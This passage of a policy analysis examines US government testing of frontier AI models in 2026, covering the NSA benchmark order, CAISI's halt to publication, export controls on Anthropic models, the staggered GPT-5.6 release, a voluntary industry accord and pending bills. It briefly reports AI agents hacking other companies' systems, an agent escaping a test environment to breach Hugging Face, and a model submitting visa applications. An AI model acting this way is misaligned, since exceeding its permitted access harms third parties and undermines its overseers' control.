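6. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Early access is meant to help them protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals.

Developers take part voluntarily. Trump also wrote that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or government approval for new models.

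The order does not mention CAISI. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has a role in the benchmark but is not among those the NSA director must consult. Even this smaller role was added late. A May draft had left the commerce secretary out of the consultations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

The wording of the third step is ambiguous. The sentence that gives the NSA director "such a determination" follows one about setting the threshold, so it literally refers to setting it. But it would make little sense for the director to set the threshold and someone else to decide which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) therefore interprets the order as giving the director both powers, which seems the most natural reading.

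In the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* incorrectly describes them as coming before its "wider release". If the partners then have the model to themselves for a few weeks, the government could see it well over a month before the public does. However, 30 days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR.

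The order also does not specify whether a developer should provide a version of the model without safeguards, or the model's weights. It requires the government to protect whatever it receives, with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and leaks by its own staff.

### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, objects that one agency both sets the standard and decides who meets it. If the NSA's benchmark measures the wrong thing, or its staff misread a result, nobody outside the agency has both the access and the expertise to notice. A developer could dispute a decision about its own model, but it would have little evidence to cite without seeing the classified tests.

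The federation proposes bringing in research centres that already work for the government under contract, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that an extra assessor would take more time and money, but considers this manageable.

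This would be a real check on mistakes but a weaker one on the NSA's own interests, because the centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An extra review would also have to fit into a period of at most 30 days.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and CISA. This is easier to carry out than its other proposal. The order contains no such criteria, although a company that gets a powerful model early has an advantage over competitors that don't.

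### The framework of August 2026

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary part of the process with AI developers. On August 3 an official said the framework was ready, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House presented it to companies the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, whatever part they had in designing it, had not seen the details before the meeting.

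People briefed at the White House told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". "National security risks" is also broader than hacking, the only ability the order tells agencies to benchmark. So the framework may cover more than the order does, or the people briefed may have described it loosely.

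The framework excludes open models. This is a strange gap, because once weights are published, nobody can recall them, so a test after release comes too late to keep the model from attackers.

Trump's order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so many observers expected to read the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone". The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

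Because the terms are secret, developers who were not invited to preview them have to decide whether to join the scheme without having read them, while their largest competitors have. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition from the left and the right was calling for the terms to be published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

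Protect Democracy's lawsuit has uncovered little. Hale (2026) reported the suit on September 3 in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Within two weeks the government had handed over 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. At the end of October, ONCD refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information. The framework does not appear to have become public since.

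### How the order fits with the agreements

The order and CAISI's agreements with developers overlap, but they differ in what they cover and who is in charge.

| Subject | CAISI's agreements | Process under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities tested | Those related to national security, including hacking and biology | Hacking |
| Models | No published rule | Those above a classified threshold, with open models reportedly excluded |
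| Government lead | CAISI | NSA director |
| Access | Before and after release, with no published time limit | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Published terms | NIST's descriptions only | The order, but not the framework |

The order does not cancel the agreements. Trump did not mention them, and a general clause preserves every department's existing legal authority. CAISI reportedly kept testing frontier models after June.

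Some officials nevertheless thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Other reports suggest that the new process uses CAISI. Semafor wrote that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, Transformer cited reports that CAISI would play a "crucial" role, and Reuters said in October that CAISI had a role in the framework.

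The order most likely operates alongside the agreements and relies partly on them. CAISI already works with the developers and has staff who know how to test their models, so the NSA would waste effort by starting from scratch. But if CAISI runs a hacking test for the NSA, the NSA director still decides what the score means. The order provides no alternative for biological and chemical weapons, so the agreements remain the main known way the government tests unreleased models for those risks.

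### The halt to publication

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo, the Journal's unnamed sources linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI could still test models and share results with other agencies.

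The White House has not publicly explained the decision. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. Security concerns are a plausible reason, because Mythos had alarmed officials that spring. Rivalry may also have contributed. Cairncross's office had proposed a competing test center in May, and the Journal described the order as a win for him and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

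Work on the framework was supposed to explain the reported pause in publishing. The framework was ready in August, but the Associated Press was still reporting in November, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the center had stopped publishing its research. The only known exception is the July assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Officials might argue that they are still putting the order into effect.

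The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. A public benchmark's questions can end up in models' training data, which is why UK AISI wrote most of its 2024 hacking challenges privately. A developer who knew the threshold could also aim to score just below it. And tests written by an intelligence agency may draw on software flaws or attack methods that the agency wants to keep from rivals.

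Results can also be dangerous. Criminals can use a detailed report on what a model can break into to choose which model to steal or jailbreak, and a description of a working jailbreak is useful to them until the developer fixes it. Confidentiality may also make companies more willing to cooperate, because under a voluntary scheme a developer could share less if it expects the government to publish its model's flaws.

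Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, argued for publication in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He wrote in the letter, released by Senator Budd's office (2026), that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had become a trusted resource for American developers. He also pointed to its DeepSeek evaluations, which had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. Such reports are useful to a government that wants companies to choose American AI.

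Budd praised the NSA's expertise and did not oppose its role. He accepted that foreign governments might try to steal or sabotage American models, and he asked for publication only "to the extent possible".

Publishing test methods and scores also lets outsiders judge how reliable the scores are. When the Safety Institute published both in 2024, outsiders could see that the same model had scored differently in two reports. Publication gives businesses a source other than the developer, which has an interest in playing down its model's flaws.

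Most of the security arguments concern test questions, jailbreaks and technical details, which CAISI could publish later or leave out, as OpenAI did when it summarised CAISI's biology tests of GPT-5.5. Justifying a complete halt requires the stronger claim that even a general conclusion would help an attacker. That may occasionally be true, but it was hardly true of Mythos, since Anthropic had itself announced how good the model was at finding software flaws. The reasons reported so far make a good case for keeping the benchmark secret but a weak one for saying nothing about any American model.

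### The request about British testing

In September the White House's ONCD asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report described in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official said the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". UK AISI had tested several American models earlier in the year, so either the policy began after those tests or it allowed UK AISI to start once the American testers had finished.

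The request has a reasonable purpose, because if a model can find flaws in government software, officials would want to repair them before more people have access to the model. But UK AISI had been finding flaws in the same companies' safeguards, and a delay could leave the developers without its findings before release. After release, British testers can use the public version, but they still need the developer's help to get one with reduced safeguards.

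Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to some American organisations. It wrote that it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners. On September 22 it released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to these launches and wrote that Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice in a month. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and it is unclear whether the company held its models back.

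On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the restriction, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed the next day that UK AISI would keep its early access. He was "very confident" that it would be able to test the latest models, but when asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

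Narayan's caution is understandable. The request appears to have had no legal force, yet at least one company seems to have followed it. UK AISI's agreements with American developers therefore depend partly on the White House's goodwill, though the US government is not known to be a party to them.

### Directors, staff and money

CAISI had little stable leadership to defend its position. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director. The White House removed him four days later, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. Burns may have stayed at the center in another job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, first reported that he would leave CAISI but then withdrew that statement.

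Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department and in the White House science office, took over CAISI and was leading it when it announced the three new agreements. He resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed his departure (SC Media, *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director of CAISI. In November he still held both jobs, so he both ran the center and represented the Commerce Department in consultations on the NSA's benchmark.

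The center is small, but its technical staff have a strong reputation. Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, was its head of AI safety. The center had about 30 employees in early 2025. No count for late 2026 appears to have been published, but ABC News reported in November that people had been leaving.

The Associated Press puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, and Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026. The figures apparently differ because only Transformer counts the center's temporary loan.

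Their comparisons with Britain fit this explanation. The Associated Press says UK AISI has about eight times the center's budget, and Transformer says almost six times. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so both outlets probably started from a British budget of roughly $85 million. The $15 million figure is better for what CAISI could spend in 2026, but the loan runs out, so $10 million is better for what it can count on every year.

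### The move towards the White House

The struggle over who manages the center began before the order. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that about six months before October, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it jointly with him. That would have been around the time Burns was removed. Even if they accepted, Commerce officials and Cairncross's office were still openly at odds in May.

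The center was renamed CAISSI as a by-product of Trump's September order on the term "Super Intelligence". NIST last changed *Super intelligence* (2017), its general page on AI, the day after that order. There is no sign that the new name changed the center's duties or its agreements with developers.

A change in who directs the center's work would matter more. On October 12 Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. ONCD had wanted to put its rival test center in Clayton's office.

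The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on November 8. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story did not name. This may be a weaker form of the October plan, with staff taking direction from the White House while remaining Commerce Department employees. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

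Critics quoted by ABC News worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings, including those about hacking and biological weapons, to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. They have a point, because testers who report to the people making decisions about AI models have a better chance of being heard. According to Transformer, CAISI had only a marginal role in the administration's decisions about Mythos and GPT-5.6, even though it seems to have tested Mythos.

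The White House could already influence CAISI, because the center answered to a commerce secretary whom Trump could dismiss. But a formal chain of command leaves more records than an informal one, which makes it easier to establish who changed a report and why. If Cairncross's office receives the reports, the official who helped stop publication would also see the testers' findings early. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department appears to have announced a formal transfer since November. As long as the center's reports on American models stay unpublished, outsiders cannot compare its findings with what the White House says about them.

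## What the government can do with a test result

After a test, CAISI can send the developer feedback and tell other agencies what it found. The developer decides whether to change its product. CAISI cannot block or delay a release or order a fix, and nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it, as Transformer wrote in July 2026. When the three newer agreements became public in May 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that officials were not blocking releases but could still influence how and when models reached the public. Within two months, officials outside CAISI had done so twice.

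As far as the public descriptions show, a company that withholds a model from testing breaks no law. CAISI can still test the public version after release. If a company releases a model before testing is finished, the testers can continue, as they did with ChatGPT Agent. A company that ignores a finding faces no known penalty. CAISI could once have put some pressure on it by publishing the result, but the administration removed that option in June.

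The hacking tests under Executive Order 14409 have a similar gap. The government gets a model for up to 30 days, but nobody knows what happens if the testers run out of time or disagree with the developer about a fix, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Because the process is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the model anyway. The center, a legal policy institute, adds that developers know they could face legal and financial retaliation if they do.

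That threat is credible because other parts of the government have powers that CAISI lacks. The Pentagon can stop buying from a company, and the Commerce Department can restrict its exports.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Anthropic turned off both models for all its customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm advised AI developers to consider whether they now needed a way to check users' nationality. Anthropic may not have had one, which would explain why it cut off Americans too.

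The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that the department had most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately notify a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials have regularly sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular customers in China. According to Just Security, no earlier letter had been nearly as broad as this one, which applied to every foreign national and to models that had previously needed no licence.

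Commerce Secretary Lutnick's later statement supports that conclusion. On June 30 he wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that the models no longer needed an export licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He specifically included "deemed exports", which occur when someone gives a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology. Anthropic had added safeguards by then and planned to restore access on July 1, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

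Anthropic said the order was a response to reported jailbreaks, which it considered minor and common to other companies' models. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently tipped off the department.

Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, but there is no sign that the results prompted the order. CAISI could have helped check Anthropic's claim about other models, since it had agreements with five developers and could have tried the same jailbreaks on all their products. If the jailbreaks had worked on all of them, there would have been little reason to restrict only Anthropic. No public account mentions such a comparison.

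The Commerce Department formally made the decision. Transformer describes the real process as a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including former AI czar David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Politico named seven officials who joined the early discussions, including the under secretary responsible for export controls but not CAISI's director, Chris Fall. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

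Fall's meetings may have shaped the safeguards that Anthropic added, which would have been a good use of CAISI's expertise, but nobody has confirmed that they did. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export office. The dates and Lutnick's statement are on the record, but accounts of who influenced whom come from press reports that mostly don't name their sources.

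Export controls were also an odd tool for this problem. They restrict who may receive a technology, so the order itself left Americans free to use a model the government considered unsafe in foreign hands. The department could still get Anthropic to repair its models, because the company wanted them back on the market.

The secrecy made it hard to rule out a political motive. A federal judge had already found that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. According to the Brennan Center, allies of the administration denied that the feud with Anthropic influenced the June order. A published test result would have made this denial easier to believe.

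### The delay of GPT-5.6

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that ONCD and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. The request did not rely on any known legal power. Axios cited one unnamed source and described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

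The next day, OpenAI confirmed that customers would need government clearance to use the model, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites a report that officials wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hackers or hostile governments could use the model. The criteria for approving customers were unclear.

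OpenAI probably did not feel free to refuse. Tom's Hardware cited unnamed sources who said that Lutnick had phoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to warn him against a public release without prior approval. Anthropic's two models were still offline at the time, so Altman could easily see what might happen if OpenAI refused. He told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long-term model" for releases.

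The restriction lasted about two weeks. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and the company announced a public launch for July 9. The source said that CAISI had run additional tests and that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A White House official disputed the "green light", saying in a statement that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

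The official was probably right about the law, since Trump's order rules out mandatory licensing and nobody has identified another power that applied. The statement is much less convincing as a description of what happened, because OpenAI had said publicly that its customers needed government clearance and had made clear that it would have preferred a different kind of release.

CAISI's results may have mattered more in OpenAI's case than in Anthropic's, because the tests came between the restriction and the launch. But the government has not published the results, and nobody has named a change that OpenAI made because of them. Transformer describes CAISI's role in both the delay and the approval as peripheral. Both this and Axios' account could be true if CAISI did the technical check and White House officials made the decision. The officials may also have wanted to end the restriction anyway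 and found a reassuring test convenient.

### The September 2026 accord

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On September 29, Trump signed a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch that day, according to the Associated Press story *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

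The signers promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports, according to a later version of the story, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies also agreed to work to keep their tools from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord leaves open whether the steps will become law "over time", and the companies had already taken or promised some of them.

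A White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took up the work in October. It has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI, and it asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). A State Department spokesman told Gold that the task force's first "action" followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications (*Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). As with Mythos, no CAISI finding is known to have prompted the action.

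In December the six companies agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

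The accord could add a useful check because an auditor with access to a company's staff and records can see whether it follows its own safety procedures, while CAISI's tests mostly examine the model. But the accord creates no legal duty, and none of its reported terms require a company to give CAISI a model, wait for a test or respond to a finding. The auditors report to the boards of the companies that hire them and have no deadline to finish their work.

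ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The December deadlines make the simplest failures easier to spot, such as a company not having an auditor on January 1.

### Bills in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced furthest of the bills and would change the least. The House Science Committee voted for it unanimously on June 25, 2026. It would establish CAISI in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill authorises $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

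The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the amount "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying it was not yet possible to know how much CAISI needed. Two sources gave Transformer another explanation, that House rules prevented the committee from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

A founding statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish or redirect CAISI. The bill would also require a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it more authority. But the bill would not let CAISI demand a model or stop a release. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill since.

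Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a much broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license private organisations to audit frontier developers. The audits would take place twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Each developer would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

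The draft would also have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By July, the draft had almost no chance in the current Congress, according to Transformer, and its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

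Later proposals went further. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. House members responded with a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that includes federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In November, 26 House members started an AI safety caucus. Seven were Republicans, which is notable because the White House opposes regulation, according to Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026).

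*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December 4 there were three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would test or audit | Could the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
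| AI Security and Innovation Act | Passed by a House committee in June | CAISI, by agreement | No |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, stalled | Licensed private auditors | No such power reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised by Trahan | Independent organisations | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Yes, every advanced model would need approval |
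| SAFE AI Act | Bipartisan discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, by order of the commerce secretary |

The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that a company uses only internally. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. By comparison, the government restricted and then released both companies' models within a few weeks in June and July.

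None of these bills is likely to pass soon. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and unfinished bills lapse with it. Democrats will have more power in the next Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues, but Trump could veto a bill and has opposed regulation.

### Whether testing needs legal force

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that companies share more with a partner than with a regulator. Their best evidence is from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers close access and fixed flaws the testers found. A company that feared losing its licence might have submitted a more polished model and dealt with the testers through lawyers.

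Critics argue that companies will stop cooperating voluntarily when acting on a finding would cost them a lot of money. On September 16, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and others, including Consumer Reports, wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding standards written by the government and mandatory independent audits. CAISI's public record does not show whether the critics are right, because no published result gave a company a strong reason to cancel a profitable launch. The 2025 fixes show that companies will repair flaws when repairs are quick, but not whether they would shelve a model.

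The June cases weaken a common argument for voluntary terms, that they spare companies from compulsion. Anthropic lost access to its own market for more than two weeks, and OpenAI had to let officials choose its customers. The government did this without a published standard, a public test result or a clear way to appeal. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a statement Anthropic made after the June order, which said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but its experience gives developers a good reason to prefer predictable law to a secretary's discretion.

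There is also a little evidence that companies still cooperate when compelled. OpenAI reportedly kept experts in Washington to help the testers while its launch was on hold. This is one case from an unnamed source, and a company under pressure might answer more questions to get its product released but volunteer less about the product's weaknesses.

UK AISI is the best example of a tester with influence but no regulatory powers. Transformer attributes its stronger position partly to close ties with the rest of the British government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and it has far more staff and money than CAISI. This suggests CAISI could become more influential without a new law if officials gave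 it more resources and asked for its advice before they acted.

But UK AISI is not known to have stopped a release that a developer wanted, so its influence is untested in the situation where the argument for compulsion is strongest. Its successes, like CAISI's, are mostly repairs to safeguards. It also had no legal right to the models when the White House asked for American tests to come first, and its ties to the British government didn't help much with a company in another country. CAISI would have less of this problem because the developers are American.

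The evidence is stronger for requiring developers to submit major models and answer serious findings in writing than for licensing every advanced model, as in the MONITOR Act. The first would work even without a pass mark. Licensing depends much more on the quality of the tests, because a wrong result could keep a safe model off the market or give a dangerous one official approval.

Whether a power to block models could be trusted would also depend on who used it. The removal of Collin Burns as CAISI's director and the secrecy of the June order both give reason for doubt. The Brennan Center wants Congress to consider an independent authority to test and possibly license models, which would be harder for a White House to influence. That authority would still need testers. The SAFE AI Act would require the most, because it would place government evaluators inside every company it covers. The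 only bill to have passed a committee would fund CAISI at $20 million a year.
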